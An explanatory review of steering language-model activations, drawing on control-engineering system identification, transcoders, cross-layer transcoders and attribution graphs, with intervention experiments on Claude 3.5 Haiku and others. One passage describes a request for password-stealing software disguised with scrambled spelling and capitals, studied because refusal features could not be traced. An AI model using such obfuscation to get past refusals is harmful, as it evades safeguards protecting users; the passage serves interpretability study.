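# System identification of neural network internals before steering them

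## What it means to identify a network before steering it

Activation steering changes a neural network's behaviour by editing its internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. System identification is an older practice from control engineering. Before engineers control a machine or a chemical plant, they disturb it, record how it responds, and use the records to build a model that predicts further responses. Researchers have recently begun to combine the two. They build a simpler model of a language model's internals, called a surrogate here, use it to work out which edit should produce the wanted behaviour, and then apply that edit to the real network. Whether the extra step is worthwhile depends on how well the surrogate predicts what an edit will do.

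### The residual stream and the usual recipe

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write one layer as two additions to the vector x of a token:

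x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x_next = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

Norm rescales the vector. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector, and this running sum is the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Anything an experimenter adds to the stream at layer 10 therefore reaches every later layer, which is why steering works.

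The standard recipe needs two sets of prompts, say enthusiastic product reviews (set B) and complaints (set A). The experimenter runs both through the model, records the activations at one layer, and takes the difference in means, as *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) sets out:

v = mean activation over B − mean activation over A

x ← x + αv

The vector v is the steering vector, and the number α is its strength. With a positive α the model should write more warmly, and with a negative α more sourly. According to the summary in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), one version of this method, Activation Addition, uses a single contrasting pair of prompts and adds the vector at one token position, while another, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages over many pairs and adds the result at every position during generation. Averaging helps because features peculiar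 to one pair, such as its topic or length, tend to cancel out.

The recipe doesn't specify which layer to steer or how strongly. Experimenters usually find both by trial on held-out prompts, and a model with 36 layers and ten candidate strengths has 360 possible settings for each behaviour. Testing only one fixed layer shortens the search, but *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) points out that this can make steering look unreliable when a strong intervention exists at another layer. If the strength, α, is too high, the model puts its probability on a handful of tokens or gives output that hardly depends on the prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses this breakdown mathematically and describes the choice of α as still largely heuristic. Its theory bounds the range of strengths worth searching, but experimenters still have to search within that range.

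Two statistics can narrow the choice of layer with less computation. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* measures how nearly parallel the difference vectors from 500 contrasts are at each layer, and finds that effective interventions are more common at layers where the vectors are closer to parallel. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) measures how cleanly the two sets of activations separate along v, which requires no extra runs of the model. Both statistics help locate promising layers, but they are computed from unedited activations and don't involve the layers downstream of the edit, so they can't predict how far the output will move.

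"Identification" has different meanings in representation engineering and control engineering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, divides steering into identification, operationalization and control. In the survey, identification means finding how the network represents a concept, which the difference in means already does. A control engineer would use the word for finding out how the network responds when someone pushes along that direction.

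### What control engineers do first

Lotfi Zadeh coined the term system identification in 1956. Ljung, in *Perspectives on System Identification*, treats it as statistical model building for systems whose future depends on their past. The vocabulary is small. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write such a system as

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k),  y_k = h(x_k, v_k)

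where k counts time steps. The state x is what one must know about the system now in order to predict it, the input u is what the engineer can set, and the output y is what the instruments show; w and v stand for disturbances and measurement noise (this v has nothing to do with the steering vector). Take a tank of water with an electric immersion heater, an example of Ljung's. The input is the voltage, and the output is the temperature of the water.

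The engineer starts by choosing a model structure, the family of models to search. For a heater, a linear model from voltage to temperature will fail however much data one collects, because temperature depends on the heater's power, which is proportional to the square of the voltage. Ljung instead squares the voltage first and fits a linear model to the result. The engineer then runs an experiment, varying the input and recording the output, and picks the model in the family that best fits the recorded data.

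A flexible enough family of models can fit almost any data, so a good fit proves little. The engineer therefore validates the model on data that wasn't used to fit it. For ordinary curve fitting with d adjustable parameters and N measurements, Ljung gives the expected squared error on new data as roughly (1 + d/N)/(1 − d/N) times the error on the data used for fitting. With 1,000 measurements, the expected error on new data is about 22% larger for 100 parameters and three times as large for 500. The engineer uses the model only after validating it, usually for prediction or to design a controller.

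The experiment is the easiest stage to neglect. A week of data at constant voltage shows where the temperature settles but not how fast it responds to a change. Engineers call an input persistently exciting when it varies enough to reveal the dynamics. MIT OpenCourseWare's *System Identification, Estimation, and Learning* (2006) defines an input as persistently exciting of order n if no fixed set of n weights, apart from all zeros, makes the weighted sum of its n most recent values zero at every moment. A constant voltage fails at n = 2, because the weights 1 and −1 cancel it. The order must be at least the number of parameters one wants to estimate. For linear systems whose rules do not change over time, a sufficiently exciting input determines the dynamics uniquely, a result that *The shortest experiment for linear system identification* (2024) attributes to Jan Willems and coauthors.

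A thermostat makes the tank harder to identify because it keeps the temperature nearly constant. According to the lecture notes, data from a system held near its set point may be too poor to identify it. Language models have a similar problem, since ordinary text moves the activations a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others.

### A model good enough for its use

For a long time engineers identified a model as well as they could and then designed the controller as though the model were the real system, an approach they call certainty equivalence. Gevers (2005), in *Identification for Control*, dates the serious joint study of the two steps for simplified models to around 1990. An exact model is best for every purpose, but an approximate one has errors, and it matters whether they fall where the controller will operate. In identification for control, engineers therefore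 judge a model by how well a controller designed on it performs on the true system.

Gevers gives an example of a model that predicts badly without feedback but works well for designing a feedback controller. In the true system, the output changes at a rate equal to the input minus the output, whereas in the model the rate equals the input alone. Under a constant input of 1, the true output settles at 1 while the model's output grows without limit. But if strong feedback sets the input to 100 times the gap between a target and the current output, then with a target of 1 the true system settles at 0.99 and the model at 1.

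Two systems can also respond alike to a constant input but behave differently under feedback. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* borrows an example from a textbook by Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray, in which the second system equals the first plus two lags of 0.025 seconds each. Under a constant input, their outputs rise along almost the same curve. When each output is fed back with the gain in the example, the first system settles while the second oscillates more and more widely. An engineer who compared the two only at rest or under a constant input would have no warning of this instability.

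Most activation steering is closer to the constant input than to the feedback loop. The experimenter adds a fixed vector, and nothing measures the result and corrects it, though some newer steering methods use feedback controllers that do. Without feedback, the danger in the second example does not arise, but nothing compensates for the surrogate's errors, as feedback did in the first.

### Reading a network as a dynamical system

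These ideas apply to a neural network if we treat depth as time. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, do this explicitly for the GPT-2 family. Each layer is one time step, the activation of the last token is the state, and the steering edit is the input.

| Control term | Immersion heater | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | One second | One layer |
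| State | Water temperature | Residual-stream activation at the last token |
| Input | Heater power | Vector added to the activation |
| Output | Thermometer reading | Score for a concept at the final layer |
| Excitation | Varied voltages | Varied prompts and trial edits |
| Validation | A fresh recording | Prompts absent from the fitting data |

Nettasinghe and Joseph also use separate prompts for each stage, as an engineer would. For each task they draw three sets, nominally of 400, 200 and 200 prompts for each of two classes. They compute the steering directions from the first set, build the surrogate from the second, and use the third to compare the surrogate's predictions with measurements on the real network.

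The analogy is loose in several places. The largest difference is that an engineer has only a few noisy instruments to measure a plant, whereas a researcher with access to the weights has the network's exact equations, can record every activation, and can repeat a run from the same starting point as often as necessary. The researcher's task is therefore more to simplify than to discover. Control engineers use the term "model reduction" for simplifying a known model, and Ljung, who says that identification is really approximation, regards the two as closely related. The network needs simplifying because a person can't plan edits from the full equations. Running the network shows what any one edit does, but there are far too many possible edits to test them all.

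Even when a system's equation is known exactly, a linear model fitted to its data can depend heavily on the choice of input. Ljung gives an example from Martin Enqvist's work, y = u + 0.01u³, a system with no dynamics and a cubic term that looks negligible. For one bounded input, the best-fitting linear model is dynamic and has a very high gain at low frequencies, which makes it very different from y = u, the model obtained by dropping the cubic term.

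When layers are treated as time steps, the sequence is short, and the update rule changes at each step because every layer has its own weights. Attention also draws on other tokens, so the last token's activation is a complete state only if the other tokens' activations stay fixed. Nettasinghe and Joseph freeze them for this purpose. Text generation adds a second time axis because the model writes one token, appends it to the text and runs again. An edit that changes one word therefore changes the input to every later run. Nguyen and colleagues note that earlier control-theoretic work on language models mostly studied this token-by-token process. A surrogate of the layer-by-layer dynamics covers a single pass, so using it to forecast a whole paragraph is a further extrapolation.

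### Linearization and the kinds of surrogate

Much of the simplification rests on derivatives. The Jacobian of a map is the matrix of its first derivatives, which says how a small change in each input changes each output. Linearization replaces the map by its Jacobian near a chosen point:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

For a function with one input and one output, the Jacobian is the slope. For y = u + 0.01u³, the slope is 1 at u = 0 and 4 at u = 10, so the same function has quite different linearizations at different points. In a transformer, multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the approximate effect of a small early edit on a late activation.

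Three kinds of surrogate model are common in this work. Replacement models replace the network's MLP layers with transcoders, which are sparse models trained to reproduce those layers' outputs. Local linear models use the Jacobians around a single prompt, often reduced to a few dozen dimensions. Averaged Jacobians take the mean over many prompts, which produces one fixed matrix for all prompts but loses the differences between them.

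### Two kinds of accuracy

A surrogate can be accurate in two senses. Observational accuracy is how well it predicts the network's activations and outputs when nobody intervenes. Interventional accuracy is how well it predicts the change that follows an edit. Steering requires interventional accuracy, but observational accuracy is much easier to measure because it requires only ordinary text.

A surrogate can match a network's output perfectly on ordinary prompts and still mispredict the effect of an intervention. Suppose that two activations, a and b, are always equal on ordinary prompts, and that the output is 2b. The surrogates 2a, a + b and 2b then all have perfect observational accuracy. If we add 1 to a and leave b alone, they predict that the output will rise by 2, 1 and 0 respectively, and only the last is right. More ordinary text would not help, because it never changes a without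 changing b equally. This is a failure of excitation, and fixing it requires an experiment that changes a and b separately.

In simulated systems, where the true hidden state is known, *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) found that recovery of that state improved with more interventions, more varied intervention sizes and less regular timing. How well a model predicted when run forward was a better guide to whether it had found the true state than how well it reconstructed the recordings. The method did poorly when interventions only added to the state, and improved steadily as they came closer to clamping it at a set value. That result is awkward for steering, where edits are mostly additions. The comparison is limited, though, because the states of these systems had to be inferred, while a transformer's activations can be observed directly.

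Nettasinghe and Joseph measure interventional accuracy directly. They add a small multiple of the steering vector at one layer of the real network, subtract the same amount in a second run, and divide the difference between the two final scores by the total change in the edit. This gives the gain at that layer, which they compare with the surrogate's prediction. The result applies only to edits of the size tested. Take y = u + 0.01u³ again, linearized at zero. For an edit of 1, the surrogate predicts a change of 1 and the true change is 1.01. For an edit of 10, it predicts 10 and the true change is 20.

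## Replacement models built from transcoders

The replacement model keeps more of the original network than the other two kinds of surrogate. It leaves attention, normalization and the residual stream in place and replaces only the MLP layers with substitutes that are easier to analyse. The MLPs are the natural part to replace because they contain much of a transformer's nonlinearity, and because a single MLP neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The substitutes consist of features, which are units that are active on few inputs and often have a readable meaning, such as "Polish surname" or "about to say a word beginning with D". An experimenter can then plan an edit by working out how much a change in one feature would change the others and, through them, the output.

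### Why sparse autoencoders are not enough

The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write it as two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is an activation, f is a much longer list of feature activations, most of them zero, and x̂ is a reconstruction of x. The function σ sets low values to zero. Training adjusts the weights until x̂ is close to x with few features active. An SAE can therefore break an activation into readable parts, but x and x̂ belong to the same point in the network, so the two equations don't describe what the next MLP will do with x.

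Suppose an experimenter has one SAE before an MLP and another after it, and wants to know how much an early feature z contributes to a later feature z′. A standard estimate multiplies z by a derivative, which the chain rule splits in two:

z × ∂z′/∂z = z × (∂z′/∂y)(∂y/∂z)

where y is the activation of the MLP. The factor ∂y/∂z depends on which neurons the current input has switched on, so it changes from prompt to prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the difficulty with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt may show that this feature activates a certain later feature. It leaves open whether English surnames would do the same, and whether the Polish-surname feature sometimes fires without any such effect. Averaging over many prompts gives a general figure but loses what happens on each of them.

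### How a transcoder bridges the MLP

Dunefsky and colleagues got round this by changing the training target. Their transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and has to predict the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The first term of the loss penalizes wrong predictions, and the second penalizes the total activation of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Others had proposed the idea before, but Dunefsky and colleagues developed it, using language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

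Each feature has an encoder vector e, the direction it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector d, the direction it writes back. Since the transcoder stands in for the whole MLP, nobody has to follow an influence through the neurons any more. The direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j at the same token is

z_i × (d_i · e_j)

The activation z_i depends on the prompt, but the dot product is the same for every prompt because it contains only trained weights. The same method can be applied to the model's vocabulary to find which tokens would activate a feature most, without running the model on any text. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", most of them endings of Polish surnames.

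Transcoder features were no less interpretable than SAE features, even though transcoders predict a computation rather than reconstruct a state. In a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M, an open research model, Dunefsky and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

### The cross-layer transcoder

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept tends to appear as a separate feature in many layers, because networks often amplify a piece of information over many layers and each transcoder needs its own copy of the feature. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for which per-layer transcoders produce a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The paper's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a single feature write to many layers, which collapses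 the chain into features in layer 1.

A CLT starts with an encoder at each layer ℓ, which reads the residual stream x^ℓ:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 1, for example, 0.9 becomes 0 and 1.4 stays 1.4. Each feature has its own learned threshold.

Next come the decoders. A feature that reads at layer 3 has one decoder vector for layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on to the last layer. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what all features at that layer and earlier ones write there:

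ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

Training then minimizes the sum of two losses, where y^ℓ is the true MLP output:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so an inactive feature adds nothing to the penalty and a strongly active one adds about λ. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features. The factor ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ is the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. Without it, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoders to match, which would not make the features any sparser.

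Ameisen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

### The replacement model and the local replacement model

The replacement model runs the original network and computes attention as usual, but replaces each MLP's output with the CLT's prediction. This is harder than the task the CLT was trained on, because in training it received clean activations from the original network. In the replacement model, earlier prediction errors alter the activations that every layer after the first receives, and these errors can compound.

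To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a more accurate version, the local replacement model. They run the original network once on the prompt and keep its attention patterns (the weights that set how much each token draws on each earlier one) and normalization denominators. They also compute the CLT's error, y − ŷ, at every layer and token, and add it back as a constant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the same three steps. On that prompt, the local replacement model exactly reproduces every activation and output of the original.

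The replacement model's output must match the original model's exactly, because the error terms supply whatever the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) missed. Even a CLT that predicted zero everywhere would produce an exact match, so the match is no evidence that the replacement model accurately predicts the effects of interventions. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function only near one point.

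Replacing the MLPs with transcoders makes the interactions between features linear, provided the attention weights and normalization denominators are held fixed. The residual stream only adds. An attention head mixes linear functions of the tokens' activations using weights it computes from those same activations, so it becomes linear once the weights are fixed. Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size, so with a fixed denominator it multiplies the vector by a constant. The input to each feature is then a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features plus some constants, and the only remaining nonlinearity is the feature's own threshold.

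Fixing these quantities means that the local replacement model can respond to an edit differently from the real network, which is easiest to see for normalization. If an edit doubles the length of the vector entering a normalization step, the real network divides by a denominator twice as large, so the output doesn't change. In the local replacement model, the denominator stays fixed, so the output doubles.

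### Attribution graphs

Linearity makes it possible to draw the computation as a graph. An attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: the prompt's token embeddings (the vectors with which the tokens enter the network), the active features, the error terms, and the logits, which are the scores of possible next tokens before the model converts them into probabilities. For a source feature s at layer ℓ_s and a target feature t at layer ℓ_t, the edge is

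A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

w_{s→t} = Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t} (W_dec,s^{ℓ_s→ℓ})ᵀ J_{ℓ→t} W_enc,t

The Jacobian J_{ℓ→t} describes how a vector written at layer ℓ, at the source's token, arrives at the target's layer and token while attention patterns, denominators and MLP outputs stay constant. It is a sum over all routes through the residual stream and the attention heads. In words, the formula takes what s writes at each layer, carries it forward to t, and measures how much of it lies along the direction that t reads. The feature's preactivation, its value before the threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges:

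h_t = Σ_s A_{s→t}

In an example with invented numbers, a target in layer 5 has a threshold of 1.0. Feature A reads at layer 2 and reaches the target by writing to layers 2, 3 and 4, so its weight has three parts.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A, layer 2 | 3.0 | 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4 | +1.2 |
| Feature B, layer 4 | 2.0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Token embeddings | | | +0.4 |
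| Error nodes | | | +0.3 |
| Preactivation | | | 1.4 |

The preactivation exceeds the threshold, so the target is active at 1.4. Halving A would reduce its edge to 0.6 and the preactivation to 0.8. That is below the threshold, so the target's activation would drop to 0, not to the 0.8 expected from the edges alone. The error nodes contribute 0.3 before and after the edit because the local replacement model treats them as constants. In the real network, the difference between the MLP's output and the CLT's depends on the MLP's input and will usually change with the edit.

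Ameisen and colleagues present a graph of how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these feed a "say DAG" feature and the output. Raw graphs are too large to read, with up to millions of edges even for short prompts. Pruning the least influential nodes typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

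Such a graph holds for only one prompt. Planning an edit that should work across many prompts would be easier with weights that don't depend on the prompt, like the dot products of Dunefsky and colleagues. Ameisen and colleagues also tried this but ran into interference, where many of the largest fixed weights connect features that are never active together in ordinary text. They got more readable connections by scaling each weight according to how strongly the two features are active together. This is sensible for explaining how the model processes ordinary text but less safe for steering, because an edit can activate a combination of features that never occurs in ordinary text, making the ignored weights matter.

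### How closely the replacements match

The simplest test leaves out the error terms and checks how often the replacement model's most probable next token matches the original's. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT matches on 50% of prompts. They sampled the prompts at random from a public collection of pretraining-style text, but kept only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial continuations. Agreement on unfiltered text is probably higher, since the filter removes the tokens that are easiest to get right. For steering, though, the less certain tokens are arguably the ones that matter, because an edit can change them most easily.

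The same CLT has a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% when measured layer by layer, with an average of 88 features active per token. Claude 3.5 Haiku is evidently harder to approximate, since even its largest CLT, with three times as many features in total and 235 active per token, has an error of 21.7%.

Two further scores measure how much of an attribution graph the error nodes account for. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by each node's influence on the output, that comes from features and tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens when traced all the way back. A single error node on a path lowers the replacement score more than the completeness score, since all the influence that enters there counts as unexplained.

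For one example graph, from a prompt about patent examiners that ends in "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Completeness was 0.80 and 0.78. The CLT also did better on average across their evaluation prompts, where switching to it from per-layer transcoders brought the largest improvement of any change in method. Path length probably explains why the two kinds of transcoder differ much more in replacement score than in completeness. In another example graph, influence passes through 2.3 steps on average with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If errors supply 20% of the input at each of 2.3 steps, about 60% of the influence traces back to tokens (0.80^2.3). With 22% at each of 3.7 steps, about 40% does. These results are close to the reported replacement scores, though the path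 lengths come from a different prompt.

Newer transcoders for open-weight models have better reported scores, but they were tested differently. In *CLT-Forge*, which presents an open-source library for training CLTs, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Yet their CLTs explain only 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, an error of 20–30%, which is roughly twice that of the 18-layer model's CLT. Their graph scores are better despite the worse reconstruction, which suggests that these scores depend a good deal on the network and the choice of prompts. It would therefore be a mistake to rank transcoders by comparing scores from different papers.

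*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures. It studied how Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters manage stored facts about a user. With per-layer transcoders, the replacement model's top token matched the original's 97.3–98.7% of the time. The test used 50 prompts for each of three memory operations, and each prompt ended partway through a structured record. For one operation, the next word had to be ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE, which is a much easier test than open text with a confidence filter. The appendix describes a local replacement model with error terms but doesn't specify whether the fidelity test removed them. If it didn't, near-perfect agreement is guaranteed, because the error terms make up the difference between the replacement model and the original. The result therefore isn't evidence of progress over the 50% figure,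 which *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November 2026, still cites.

Outside language, *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a test that clearly omits the error terms. It replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator, FLUX.1 [schnell], and ran the model on 512 prompts. The pictures kept their composition, objects and style but lost fine details such as textures and small objects. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing the MLP outputs at every layer of image classifiers barely affected accuracy as long as the replacement applied only to the token that summarizes the image. When it also applied to the tokens for individual patches of the image, errors from the early layers accumulated.

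In 2025, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with collaborators at five organisations, reported fine-tuning a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's output probabilities closer to the original's. The divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Better output matching did not produce a graph with fewer gaps, so output matching alone is not enough to choose a transcoder for planning edits.

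### What the training costs

Every feature in a CLT needs a decoder for its own layer and each later one, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with 65,536 features at each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, whose activations have 2,048 entries. With 136 pairs of layers, the CLT has about 18 billion decoder parameters and another 2 billion encoder parameters, while the network it models has little more than one billion parameters. The CLT is simpler only in that few of its features are active at a time.

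Their training run took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours, for 300 million tokens of text. Compression reduced the storage needed for the activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features would take about 210 H100-hours to train on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and one with 5 million features about 3,844 on the 9B version. That is about 18 times the compute for a network 4.5 times larger. Training is only done once, and each attribution graph is then quick to compute. Mao and colleagues needed about four minutes per prompt for an 8-billion-parameter model.

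These costs limit what outside researchers can use. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* release includes single-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) used open CLTs for models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. The largest of these CLTs had 2.5 million features, compared with 30 million in the CLT for Haiku, and steering effects varied in size by six orders of magnitude across the CLTs.

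### What the construction leaves out

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there. On familiar text, enough of the graph can usually still be traced to be useful. Ameisen and colleagues show a case where too little can, a request for password-stealing software disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, presumably because the CLT was trained on little similar text. As a result, the features behind the refusal could not be traced to anything in the prompt. This is a problem for safety steering, which often has to handle odd and adversarial prompts. Lindsey and colleagues likewise report that error nodes often block the important paths.

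A graph also contains only active features, although a feature can matter because it is inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are suppressed when it recognizes a familiar name. When the model invents facts about someone, it does so partly because these features stayed off, so the graph leaves out part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by pairing prompts about known names, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about unknown ones, such as the made-up "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. The omission is serious when planning an edit. In the worked example above, a feature with a preactivation of 0.8 would be missing from the graph, but adding 0.3 would activate it.

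The largest omission is attention. Since the attention patterns come from the original run, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. If a text has mentioned Aunt Sally and later stops at the word "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omits the step in which the model looked up what had followed "Aunt" the first time. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph leads back from the answer "B" to a feature that marks option B as correct, but doesn't show how the model selected 1945. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind. A steering edit that works by redirecting attention would have no effect by that route in such a surrogate.

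Two groups have since tried to include attention in replacement models. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced both the attention layers and the MLPs of Leela Chess Zero. Each attention feature has its own attention pattern and carries a single number from square to square, and only a few features are active at a time. To find the edges, they subtract a feature's contribution during a run and record how much later features and the probability of a move change. Each edge therefore measures the effect of a small intervention and is not calculated from fixed weights.

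Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid replacement layers because transcoders have a different mathematical form from the network, which they argue makes it hard to predict how the network will behave on text unlike the text studied. Their method splits the network's own weight matrices, including those of attention, into simple pieces that add up to the original. It trains the pieces so that, on any given input, removing any combination of the unneeded ones leaves the output nearly unchanged, even if the combination is chosen to change the output as much as possible. So far they have applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

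## Trying planned interventions on the original network

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so a prediction based on it is only a hypothesis about the original network. To test it, experimenters pick a feature, or a group of features with the same role (a supernode), and use the graph to predict what will change if they suppress or strengthen it. They then make that edit while running the original network and record later features' activations and the next-token probabilities. The transcoder still defines the directions they edit and the features they read out, but the network's own layers compute the effects of the edit.

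### How the edit enters the network

The edit is simple with a per-layer transcoder because each feature writes at only one layer. The experimenter multiplies the feature's activation by a factor M and adds the resulting difference, (M − 1) × activation × decoder vector, to the output of the real MLP. A factor of 0 removes the feature, and a factor of −1 reverses it.

A CLT feature writes at its own layer and at later ones. Adding the difference at each of those layers as the network runs can count the feature's effect twice. Suppose the MLP in layer 1 writes 1 unit along some direction on the word "Texas", and the MLP in layer 2 reads this unit and writes another. A CLT can reproduce both outputs with a single feature that writes 1 unit at each layer. Doubling the feature should make each layer write 2. But the extra unit at layer 1 already makes the real layer-2 MLP write 2, and adding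 the feature's layer-2 decoder vector raises this to 3.

| | Layer 1 writes | Layer 2 writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Planned effect of doubling the feature | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Decoder vector added at both layers | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 5 |
| Constrained patching up to layer 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Suppression fails in the same way. Subtracting the feature at both layers leaves −1 instead of 0, because the layer-2 MLP has already stopped writing the feature when the experimenter subtracts its contribution.

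Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching. They choose a last layer for the edit, use the unedited run to compute the edited MLP outputs up to that layer, and hold those outputs fixed. The network responds freely only after that layer. If the edit covers layers 1 to 5, a feature at layer 3 will change in response, but its change can't affect the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 because they are already fixed.

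Iterative patching, the alternative from Ameisen and colleagues, keeps these knock-on effects. After each edited layer, it recomputes the features that read from the altered stream, and at the end of the range it passes the final state back to the network. But within the range, the CLT rather than the original network predicts the knock-on effects, and each round of encoding and decoding adds error. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use constrained patching to check the edges of a graph.

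### Acronyms, sums and state capitals

Ameisen and colleagues reversed the feature groups for the "DAG" acronym from the previous section, one at a time. Reversing the features for "Digital", "Analytics" or "Group" weakened the features for that word's initial, and the "say DA_" group responded to reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics", as expected from the graph.

The sum 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a sharper test because the answer is a number. According to the graph, the model computes the sum along parallel paths. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 ("_6") and 9 ("_9") feed a lookup feature for that pair of endings, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. Other paths combine the rough sizes of the numbers into an estimate near 92. The paths meet in a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95.

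When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the "_6" group, the whole last-digit path weakened, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. They advise against reading much into number patterns in such answers. One possible explanation for the 98 is that, with the 6 gone, the model adds the remaining 9 to itself, gets 18, and keeps the 8. By the same reasoning, reversing "_9" should leave 6 + 6 = 12 and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91.

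Someone planning an edit from this graph could predict which aspect of the answer would change, but not what it would change to. Both answers stay in the nineties, which confirms that the last digit and the size follow separate paths. Reversing the size features likewise disturbed the estimate without affecting the last-digit path. But nothing in the graph determined which digit would replace the 5, and the explanation that seemed to do so failed on its second trial. Edits further along had even less precise effects. Reversing the lookup feature spread the answers over a range of about 5, and reversing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider range.

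Replacing one concept with another allows a more specific prediction. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The graph contains an intermediate step for Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They could use the graph to predict this specific token out of many thousands. Some replacements that weren't US states also worked but needed stronger edits, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into the rest of the computation.

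The graph can also predict where an intervention will have an effect. For a rhyming couplet that ends in "rabbit", it places the choice of rhyme at the line break before the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature, the final word's probability changed only if they made the edit at that line break.

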